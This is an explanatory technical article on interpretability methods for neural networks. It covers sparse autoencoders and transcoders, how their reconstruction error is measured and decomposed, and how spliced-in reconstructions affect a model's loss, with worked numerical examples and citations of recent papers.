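# The gap between replacement models and the neural networks they are said to explain

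## What replacement models are and how they are built

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by describing the computations inside it. Large networks are hard to understand, so researchers often train a second network that is easier to understand to imitate parts of the original, and then study the imitation. A replacement model is the original network with some of its parts swapped for these imitations. What researchers learn from the replacement model is usually presented to readers as a statement about the original.

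A result from Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of planning in the Qwen-3 family of language models, can be summarized by saying that Qwen-3 14B writes "an" rather than "a" after "Someone who handles financial records is" because a feature for *accountant* activates features that promote "an". The *accountant* feature belongs to a transcoder, a sparse network with 163,840 features trained to imitate one of Qwen's layers, rather than to Qwen-3 14B itself. The link from *accountant* to "an" comes from a diagram of a modified Qwen that contains the transcoders and is adjusted to fit a single prompt. Hanna and Ameisen also switched off the planning features during the original model's ordinary run and found that it chose "an" correctly less often. Their claim therefore rests on more than the diagram, though the summary alone doesn't show this.

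### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Qwen-3 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which is called next-token prediction. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the token that actually comes next.

Each token enters as a vector of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. The running sum is the residual stream. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, one layer computes

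$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head *h* computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, called its attention pattern, and uses them to sum linearly transformed vectors from those tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a long list of hidden values, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to get a vector that is added to the residual stream. The hidden units are the model's neurons. A normalisation step rescales the vector before attention and the MLP. After the last layer, the model scores the residual stream against one vector per vocabulary token and converts these scores, called logits, into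 probabilities.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer writes remains there for later layers to read. That is why we can describe something in layer 5 as acting directly on something in layer 12.

### Why researchers left single neurons

Some early work on vision models successfully used neurons, the obvious choice, as the unit of explanation. Neurons work less well for language models, where many are polysemantic, meaning that each fires on several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. If that is right, researchers should look for a large set of directions in the space of activations (the intermediate vectors that the network computes on an input), with only a few in use on any given token.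 They call the units that stand for these directions features.

It has become less clear how strong a reason this is for abandoning neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper behind much current practice, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set neurons' weak activations to zero and compared the neurons with trained features. The neurons did substantially worse on every metric. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) got the same result on the open model Gemma 3 4B, then changed the baseline. They kept roughly the 50 strongest neuron activations per token, counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, and passed the result through one trained linear map. With these changes, the neurons preserved the model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, although they still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.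 Across 13 open transcoders, a large share of the features that fire in late layers, often around half, were near copies of single neurons.

Neurons did clearly worse than trained features on very specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best-matching unit of each kind and checked whether its strongest activation fell on the phrase. It did in 75.6% of cases for trained features and in almost none for neurons. Their tests cover dense models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and mostly English text. Superposition is still a good reason to want sparse features for fine-grained concepts and perhaps for early layers, but it is a weaker argument than it looked in 2024 that neurons are the wrong unit in general.

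### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector *x* and tries to return the same vector, by way of a long list of features that are mostly zero:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *z* has one entry per feature and is much longer than *x*. Each feature owns a row of the encoder matrix, which determines how strongly it responds to a given input, and a column of the decoder matrix, which is the direction it contributes to the output. Training minimises

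$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The squared error pulls the reconstruction toward the true activation. The sparsity penalty adds up the feature activations and pushes most of them to zero. Without the penalty, a network with more features than input dimensions could copy its input perfectly and explain nothing. Raising the coefficient λ strengthens the penalty, so fewer features fire and the reconstruction gets worse. An SAE therefore has some reconstruction error by design, because it gives up accuracy to become readable. Later designs change the nonlinearity (top-k keeps only the *k* largest activations, JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold) but make the same tradeoff.

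To label a feature, researchers look at the passages of text on which it fires most strongly and at the tokens it makes more likely.

SAEs are poorly suited to tracing a computation through an MLP layer. Suppose one SAE describes the activations before the MLP and another describes those after it. A feature in the first affects a feature in the second through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes with the input. Dunefsky and his co-authors give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence may show that it matters for some feature after the MLP, but not whether it always does, or whether a feature for English surnames would have the same effect in another sentence.

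### Per-layer transcoders

A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the MLP. Its equations are those of the SAE, but *x* is now the MLP's input and the target is the MLP's output:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$L = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

Here *z* is again the list of feature activations. In the per-layer version, each MLP layer gets a transcoder of its own.

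The gain is that the MLP's neurons drop out of the account. Write $d_A$ for the decoder vector of a feature A, and $e_B$ for the encoder vector of a feature B in a later layer. Leaving attention and normalisation aside, A's direct contribution to B on a given token is

$$z_A \cdot (d_A \cdot e_B)$$

The product in brackets depends only on the trained weights, so only A's activation varies with the text. "Feature A activates feature B" therefore means exactly that A was active and that A's decoder vector has a positive dot product with B's encoder vector. These are all properties of the transcoders. The original model enters through the data they were trained on and through the attention heads that carry A's output to other tokens.

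When transcoders were new, the main worry was that their features might be harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M, a small research model, without knowing which kind they were rating. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. The largest model they used had 1.4 billion parameters. By 2026 Hanna and Ameisen were working with per-layer transcoders on models ten times that size.

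### Cross-layer transcoders

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) a feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues define the feature activations at layer ℓ, and the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output $y^\ell$, as

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

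so the reconstruction at layer 10 draws on features from layers 1 to 10. They train all layers jointly on

$$L = \sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\big)$$

where *i* runs over the features of a layer and *c* is a constant. The tanh function levels off, so once a feature is clearly active, further activation costs almost nothing. The penalty thus comes closer to counting active features than to adding up their strengths. Multiplying by the size of the decoder vectors closes a loophole, since a feature could otherwise escape the penalty by shrinking its activation and enlarging its decoder. A per-layer transcoder is the special case in which every decoder matrix pointing to a later layer is zero, as *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) notes for image models.

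Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can give shorter explanations than per-layer transcoders. Models often amplify the same signal over several layers, which per-layer transcoders record as a chain of nearly identical features. A CLT can replace the chain with a single feature. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. However, CLTs take more compute to train, because they multiply the number of decoder parameters by roughly half the number of layers in the model. They can also depart from the model's original wiring, since a CLT feature in layer 1 may supply directly what the original model assembles in layer 9 from intermediate results. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model of the time.

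### Three objects that reports run together

The original model is the trained network that somebody wants to explain. It runs on any input, and its MLP layers are its own.

The full replacement model is the same network with the MLP outputs replaced by the transcoders' reconstructions, without correcting the reconstruction errors. Attention runs as usual. The model can run on any input, but it behaves differently from the original. Its transcoders were trained on the original model's activations, but here they receive a residual stream that earlier reconstructions have already altered, so errors compound from layer to layer. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set was fairly hard because it contained only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *Replicating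 Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports 59% token accuracy for a CLT on GPT-2 Small, with an average of 79 features active per token.

Researchers have also built replacement models for networks other than language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. When all 32 MLPs were replaced, the images kept their composition and style but lost accuracy in textures, small objects and sharp edges. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes sparse replacements for both the attention layers and the MLPs of a chess model.

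A local replacement model is a replacement model built for one prompt. Researchers add each reconstruction error back as a constant and fix attention patterns and normalisation at the values the original model produced on that prompt. The resulting model's outputs match the original's exactly on that prompt but may differ on others.

The local replacement model matches the original exactly because it adds each reconstruction's error back in. A transcoder with random weights would match just as exactly, so the match does not show that the features explain the original's computation. Yet attribution graphs depict the local replacement model, and most claims that one feature activates another come from those graphs. A paper can easily report the agreement rate of the full replacement model, draw its diagram from the local one, and state its conclusion about the original. Ameisen and colleagues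 are more careful than many of their readers, and present statements of the form "Feature A activates Feature B, which increases the likelihood of Token X" as hypotheses about the original model, which experiments on that model must then check.

### Describing activations and imitating a computation

The move from SAEs to transcoders changed more than the training target, and Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that researchers, himself included, underrated the change at the time. An SAE models representation by describing what a vector contains in terms of features. The description is valid if the features are readable and add up to the activation. Olah thinks this description may be awkward for following the model's computation but will not be misleading.

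A transcoder models an MLP's computation as a function from the MLP's input to its output, but different functions can agree on all the data anyone has tested. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by different steps. A transcoder can have readable features and low error on ordinary text and still compute its outputs in a way that the original layer never does. The two may then give different outputs on unusual inputs, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Olah built a small artificial case in which a transcoder memorised a repeated data point that the original network did not treat specially.

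Olah also argues that the divergence should stay limited, because each transcoder replaces one step and has to match the true value at the end of it. This is like requiring one sorting algorithm to match another's memory after every operation. The argument applies better to per-layer transcoders than to CLTs, whose features can skip over steps. He asks readers to give the note no more weight than a colleague's preliminary thoughts at a lab meeting.

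The distinction seems right, but an SAE is safe only for claims about content, such as "this vector contains information about accountants." Its reconstruction does not establish claims about computation, such as "the model uses that information to choose the article." Hanna and Ameisen make much the same point about earlier work on planning, which took the ability to read a future word out of a model's activations as proof that the model was planning for it.

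### What a finding has to pass

Inferring a fact about Qwen-3 from a diagram of a local replacement model takes four steps, and any one of them can fail even when the others are sound.

The first question is how accurately the transcoders reconstruct the MLPs' outputs. If they miss much of what the MLPs write on the accountant prompt, the real reason for "an" may be in the part they missed. The second question is how much the errors change the model's output, since a small error can affect exactly the information that the next token depends on, and a large one can be harmless. Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruned neurons, for example, gave poorer reconstructions but preserved the output probabilities better.

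The third link is mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues say that a CLT with zero error on its training data might still have learned a different function from the original model's. Even perfect accuracy on ordinary text therefore can't show that the mechanisms match. That evidence has to come from other sources, mainly interventions on the original model like the ones Hanna and Ameisen ran.

Even a feature that plays a real part in the model may not mean what its name suggests. Goodfire's researchers studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 Small should complete with a later year. In ordinary text, one influential feature fired most strongly around the larger years in a passage, so "greater than" would seem a fair name for it. But its direct effect on the output was to promote high numbers, especially those over 60, almost regardless of the starting year.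 It would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. The researchers could not explain the mismatch, but suspected that looking at one feature in isolation hides how features work together.

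## Reconstruction error and what it contains

The reconstruction error is whatever a stand-in, such as an SAE or a transcoder, fails to reproduce. For an SAE it is the difference between the true activation and the reconstruction,

$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

and for a transcoder it is the same difference at the MLP's output, $e = y - \hat{y}$. Each token yields one error vector per layer. Researchers usually condense these vectors into a single number by squaring their lengths, averaging over many tokens, and dividing by the variance of the activations:

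$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \text{FVU}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. FVU stands for fraction of variance unexplained, which many papers call normalised mean squared error. The FVU is 0 for a perfect stand-in and 1 for one that returns the mean activation for every token.

### A small case

Suppose activations consist of only two numbers, and we have four tokens.

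| Token | Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | (10, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (10, −1) | (10, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (10, 3) | (10, 2) | 1 |
| 4 | (10, −3) | (10, −2) | 1 |

The mean activation is (10, 0). The squared distances from it are 1, 1, 9 and 9, which average 5. The squared errors average 1, so the FVU is 1/5 and the stand-in explains 80% of the variance.

If we don't subtract the mean, the denominator becomes the average squared length of the activations, which is 105. The error falls to about 1%, and the same stand-in seems to capture 99%. The increase comes from reproducing the 10, which is the same for every token, so a constant could supply it.

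Some papers report both figures. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* gives an error ratio below 0.3 for all its replacement layers and an explained variance above 0.6. The error ratio is the average length of the errors divided by the average length of the outputs, without squaring or subtracting the mean. A length ratio of 0.3 corresponds to roughly 9% of the squared length, while an explained variance of 0.6 leaves 40% of the variance unexplained. Readers who compare replacement models across papers need to know which formula each paper used.

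If we add a fifth token with the activation (110, 0) and the stand-in reproduces it perfectly, the mean moves to (30, 0) and the average squared distance from the mean rises from 5 to 1,604. The FVU drops from 20% to 0.05%, although the stand-in reproduces the four ordinary tokens no better than before.

### Very large activations

Language models do produce tokens like the fifth. On a few tokens, often including the first in a sequence, a handful of dimensions take enormous values, which researchers call massive activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which the activations vary most.

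They split the FVU into a part along PC1 and a part for everything else, which they call content. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

Their SAEs reproduced PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the content error is about $\text{FVU}/(1-w_1)$. In the five-token example, PC1 is the first coordinate and holds 99.75% of the variance. Dividing the FVU of 0.05% by the remaining 0.25% gives the original 20%.

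For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. These were small SAEs trained on 5 million tokens, so a better one would presumably leave less unexplained. Still, any SAE could explain 99.96% of the variance and account very poorly for what distinguishes one ordinary token from another.

This matters more for some published SAEs than for others, depending on preprocessing. The content error was typically about twice the total error in Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs that Google released in 2025, but only 2% to 5% higher than the total in the older Gemma Scope and Llama Scope sets. In Qwen Scope, from 2026, it was about 99 times the total. But Qwen Scope's developers had removed extreme tokens before training. When Delisle and Tan did the same before scoring, which removed about 0.8% of the tokens, the gap almost disappeared. Dropping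 only the first token is less reliable. It cut PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Massive activations also affect what an SAE learns. On the tokens that carry them, about 63 of a standard SAE's 64 active features were at least partly aligned with PC1. Separately trained SAEs used different features to represent these activations. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal most raised the model's loss had no counterpart in a second training run. A researcher who picks out the most important features of such an SAE may mostly be studying features that another training run would not produce.

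### Averages over layers and tokens

*DifFRACT* gives a reason for normalising each layer's error before combining the layers. The outputs of the image generator's MLPs differ in typical size by a factor of about 13, so their squared errors would differ by a factor of about 170 even if every transcoder were equally good. Without normalisation, the layers with the largest outputs would dominate the combined error.

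Even when each layer counts equally, the average can be far from the value at a particular layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 36-layer model. When they allowed ten active features per layer, the average FVU was 27.64%, but the FVU was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. Their new method lets the CLT use more features in the harder layers, but it lowered the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues find many of the more abstract features in a model's middle layers, so the most interesting claims may depend on the layers that a CLT reconstructs worst.

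Researchers also choose which tokens to count. In both training and evaluation, Zhuo and colleagues discard any token whose activation norm exceeds 20 times the average at any layer. Nearly all of these tokens are the first in a sequence. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B whose developers left out the marker that opens each sequence because it made training unstable. These exclusions are sensible, but the resulting figures do not cover a token that every prompt contains.

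Google's researchers found that SAEs reconstruct tokens near the start of a passage more easily than later ones, so a test on short passages should give a lower error than one on long passages.

### How much current stand-ins miss

Those cautions apply to the errors below, which are averages over layers for three CLTs. The first two come from Ameisen and colleagues in March 2025, and the third is the best result that Zhuo and colleagues report.

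| Original model | Features in the CLT | Active per token | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | about 1.2 million | 360 | 27.07% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the original models, the training text and the CLT sizes all differ. The Qwen figure is still useful because the weights are public and anyone can check it. In the same comparison, a CLT with JumpReLU, the activation function that Anthropic used, had an error of 32.17% with 452 active features per token. About 41% of its features had stopped firing altogether.

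Haiku's CLT has three times as many features as the research model's and uses nearly three times as many per token, yet its error is almost twice as large. The 11.5% error on the small research model is therefore a poor guide to a CLT's error on a large commercial model.

SAEs fall in a similar range. Delisle and Tan's SAEs, with 64 active features per token, left 12% to 33% of the content variance unexplained.

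### Whether larger stand-ins remove the error

Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the error to CLTs that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might represent. If that were the only cause, larger CLTs should eventually remove the error.

Larger stand-ins do help, but slowly. For the Qwen3 CLTs, Zhuo and colleagues found that the error falls with the number of features per layer, $m$, and the number active per layer, $k$, as

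$$\text{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16}, \qquad \text{FVU} \propto k^{-0.13}$$

Doubling the number of features lowers the error by about 11% of its current value. At that rate, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features. Raising $k$ also lowers the error, but it gives researchers more features to interpret on every token.

These formulas have no floor, so they imply that the error can become as small as we like. But the CLTs behind the first formula span only a fourfold range in size, which is too narrow to reveal a floor. An older and larger study did find signs of one. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, work that OpenAI first released in 2024, trained SAEs with up to 16 million features on GPT-4. They fitted the normalised error as

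$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the compute spent on the SAE as a fraction of the compute spent on pretraining GPT-4. At one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the formula gives an error of about 24%. At $C = 1$, far beyond anything they trained, it still gives 14.6%. No amount of compute brings it below 9%.

The 9% is easy to over-read. The same researchers also fitted a formula for SAEs trained until they stopped improving, and there the constant term depends on the number of active features:

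$$\exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$$

This comes to about 20% for 32 active features and 16% for 512. Two fits to SAEs from the same project therefore give quite different floors, which suggests that 0.09 describes one curve rather than a fixed share of GPT-4 that SAEs can never capture. Gao and colleagues also point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct activations perfectly with one active feature per token, by having a feature for every possible activation. Such an SAE would explain nothing, so the practical limit is how far the error can fall while the features remain few enough and general enough to be useful.

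They had not expected a floor, and suggested that activations might contain something else, such as unstructured noise, but this is still a guess. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the origin of the constant as unresolved. It also cautions against attributing the constant to models representing some concepts along curves. An SAE may need more and more features to approximate a curve closely, but this alone does not imply that some error must always remain.

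### Taking the error apart

Researchers often call the unexplained remainder "dark matter", though the same survey finds that they apply the term to several different quantities. The most detailed study of it is *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024). They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because of the position effect, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

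They began with the size of the error. For each SAE they looked for a fixed vector $a$ such that

$$a \cdot x \approx \|e\|^2$$

where $x$ is the original activation. They scored the prediction by $R^2$, the share of the variation that it accounts for, and report values between 70% and 95%, with weaker predictions in the first and last few layers. Simpler clues, such as the token's identity or the length of the activation, did much worse outside the earliest layers. The activation thus contains a great deal of information about how badly the SAE will do on it.

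Next they predicted the error vector itself, using a matrix $B$:

$$B x \approx e$$

This is a harder task, since the prediction has to get the direction right as well as the size. $R^2$ ranged from 15% to 72%, and was lower for SAEs with more features or more active features. The predictable part, $Bx$, is the linear error, and what remains, $e - Bx$, is the nonlinear error. They then computed how much of the activation's variance is still unexplained after adding the linear error back to the reconstruction:

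$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx)$$

In the small case, the second coordinates of the four tokens' errors are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the average error is zero. But each of these coordinates has the same sign as the activation's second coordinate. The best linear prediction of the error is 0.4 times the activation's coordinate. This accounts for 80% of the variation in the errors, so the 20% FVU divides into 16 percentage points of linear error and 4 of nonlinear error.

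In this invented case, the linear error arises because the stand-in shrinks the second coordinate toward zero. Real SAEs also shrink activations: Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the true activations. But shrinkage isn't the main cause of their linear error, because it would make the predicted error point in nearly the same direction as the activation, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5 (1 would mean the same direction). Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs are largely failing to learn some linear parts of the activation space.

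### What grows smaller with scale

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the linear error shrank as the SAEs gained features, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant, provided the number of active features per token stayed the same. This suggests that larger SAEs improve by learning features that had been part of the linear error, and that adding features will not remove the nonlinear error. The evidence is weaker at other layers, where the nonlinear error fell somewhat with SAE size and there were few SAEs to compare.

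Engels and colleagues also compared the errors of SAEs of different sizes. They multiplied a small SAE's squared error on each token by the same constant and tested how well the result predicted a larger SAE's error on that token. It predicted the error well, though less well as the gap in size widened. Larger SAEs make smaller errors overall, but mostly perform worst in the same contexts as smaller ones.

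*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) compares SAEs with Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers. On the same layers of Pythia-160M, the sizes of the two methods' errors on individual tokens were correlated. The paper suggests that very rare features, or dense and nonlinear components, may explain this. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, but it makes it less likely that the errors are just a quirk of one SAE design.

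### Whether the nonlinear part is different in kind

The error that a linear map fails to predict might arise because the SAE's encoder chooses the wrong features, rather than because the model represents something nonlinearly. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping an SAE's decoder and replacing its encoder with a slower search for the best combination of features. Total error fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error barely changed, so a poor encoder explains at most a small part of the nonlinear error.

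They also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from a Gemma 2 9B SAE, where the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. Both new SAEs did badly, so even the linear error is not simply a set of clean features that a larger SAE would learn.

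*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) provides stronger support for the split by repeating the analysis on Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and that error was harder to predict linearly. We would expect this if part of the linear error consists of specialised features that a general SAE lacks the capacity to represent.

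Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's output, so researchers cannot disregard the nonlinear part. Replacing Gemma 2 9B's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raises the model's loss. Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction separately and measured how much of that rise it removed. Each part accounted for a share of the rise roughly proportional to its size, though the linear error may have contributed slightly more than expected.

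Information from elsewhere in the model may explain some of the error. In one Gemma 2 9B SAE, SAE outputs from the preceding attention and MLP layers and the earlier residual stream predicted up to about 10% of the total error, which could help researchers who trace circuits.

### Why the missing part is not noise

Reconstruction errors that depend on the activation recur whenever similar activations recur. Averaging over a hundred prompts about accountants therefore does not help if the transcoder misses the same thing in all of them. If the errors were random noise, a report based on 80% of the variance would be only slightly imprecise, and studying more prompts would make it more precise.

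Repeating the analysis with a larger replacement model can miss errors, because two SAEs that fail on the same tokens can give the same wrong result there. Average error can also be misleading, since a replacement model with 20% error overall may do much worse on a particular prompt. A report about one prompt should therefore give the error on that prompt, at the tokens and layers where the claimed computation happens.

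Reconstruction error most weakens claims that something is absent. If the diagram for the accountant prompt had contained no feature for *accountant* before the model wrote "an", this would not have shown that Qwen-3 14B failed to plan ahead. The transcoders might never have learned the feature, in which case whatever the model used in its place would have been in the error.

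## Loss increase when reconstructions are put back into the model

Reconstruction error measures how far a replacement model's vectors are from the true ones, but not whether the original model depends on what they leave out. To test this, researchers splice the reconstruction into the running original model in place of the true activation and measure how much the model's predictions change.

### Splicing at one location

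Suppose we have an SAE for the residual stream halfway through Qwen-3 14B, after layer 20 of 40. The test takes four steps.

1. Run the original model on a passage and record the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token.
2. Run it again on the same passage, but pause after layer 20.
3. Pass each token's residual stream vector $x$ through the SAE and put the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in its place.
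4. Run layers 21 to 40 on the reconstructions and compare the new probabilities with the old ones.

Layers 21 to 40 keep their original weights, but everything the model has computed about the passage so far reaches them through the residual stream at this point. They therefore lose whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the reconstruction error contains the information that the sentence describes an accountant, the later layers have to predict "a" or "an" without it.

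Splicing in a transcoder disrupts the model less than splicing in an SAE for the whole residual stream, because the transcoder replaces only what one MLP layer adds and leaves earlier layers' contributions to the residual stream unchanged. The same loss increase is therefore a worse result for a single-layer transcoder than for a residual-stream SAE.

The usual measure of damage is the loss increase. For a passage of $T$ tokens, where $p(t_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next,

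$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p(t_i), \qquad \Delta L = L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{original}}$$

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Suppose the loss is 3.0 nats for the original model and 3.2 with the reconstructions spliced in. The typical probability of the correct token then falls from about 5% to about 4.1%, a relative drop of 18%.

The loss increase may not be spread evenly across tokens. An average increase of 0.2 nats could mean 0.2 on every token, or 2.0 on one token in ten and nothing on the others. An increase of 2.0 nats lowers the probability of the correct token from 60% to 8%. Someone studying how the model chooses "an" therefore can't rely on a small average increase, because the increase on "an" may be large.

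### Loss recovered depends on the baseline

It is hard to tell whether 0.2 nats is a lot. Many papers therefore compare the spliced model with one that has lost the activation altogether, and report the share of the loss gap that the reconstruction closes:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss after removing the activation. The score is 100% if splicing in the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0% if it raises the loss as much as removing the activation does. Researchers can remove an activation either by setting the vector to zero or by replacing it with its average over many tokens.

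| Baseline | Loss with the baseline | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation set to zero | 10.0 | (10.0 − 3.2) / (10.0 − 3.0) | 97% |
| Activation replaced by its mean | 5.0 | (5.0 − 3.2) / (5.0 − 3.0) | 90% |

The SAE and its loss are the same in both rows, but the unrecovered share is more than three times as large in the second row.

Setting the residual stream to zero harms the model both by removing all information about the passage and by giving the later layers an input unlike any they received in training. A model with 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats if it gave each of them the same probability, so a loss of 10.0 is barely better than blind guessing. Replacing the vector with its mean also removes the information about the passage, but the later layers get a more normal input and may still be able to favour common words. I generally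 trust the mean baseline more because it comes closer to isolating the information that the reconstruction is supposed to preserve.

Gao and colleagues make a similar criticism of the zero baseline. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that an SAE can explain the model's behaviour very poorly and still get a high score. Their own 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4 scores 98.2%, which they report only in a footnote, for completeness.

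Scores also depend on location, because deleting the output of a single MLP layer usually raises the loss far less than deleting the whole residual stream. If deleting the MLP output raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.5, a transcoder with a spliced loss of 3.2 would recover just 60% of that increase. Scores for transcoders and for residual-stream SAEs are therefore not comparable, even when both use the zero baseline.

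### Converting the loss into training compute

Gao and colleagues prefer to ask how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the spliced one. Loss falls fairly predictably as training compute rises across similar language models, so researchers can plot loss against compute, find the spliced model's loss on the curve, and read off the matching compute.

To see how the conversion works, suppose that near the top of the curve each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.15 nats. This number is invented, and the true slope differs from one series to another. Then

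$$\frac{C_{\text{equivalent}}}{C_{\text{original}}} = 10^{-\Delta L/0.15}$$

A loss increase of 0.05 nats would correspond to a model trained with 46% of the original compute, and an increase of 0.15 nats to one trained with 10%. The SAE in our example recovered 97% of the loss when measured against the zero baseline, but its loss increase of 0.2 nats would correspond to a model trained with 4.6% of the original compute.

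Gao and colleagues report that GPT-4 with the 16-million-feature SAE inserted has a loss "corresponding to 10% of the pretraining compute of GPT-4." OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), gives the same figure as "roughly 10x less compute", but refers to the model's performance rather than its loss. OpenAI lists this among the method's limitations and adds that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts may require billions or trillions of features.

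The SAE's scores of 98.2% and 10% can both be correct. The 98.2% comes from comparing the spliced GPT-4 with a broken model (the zero baseline), and the 10% comes from comparing it with other working models by training compute. Developers use most of their training compute on the last small reductions in loss, and those reductions separate a frontier model from its weaker predecessors. The 10% is therefore more relevant to a researcher who wants to explain what the frontier model can do that its predecessors can't.

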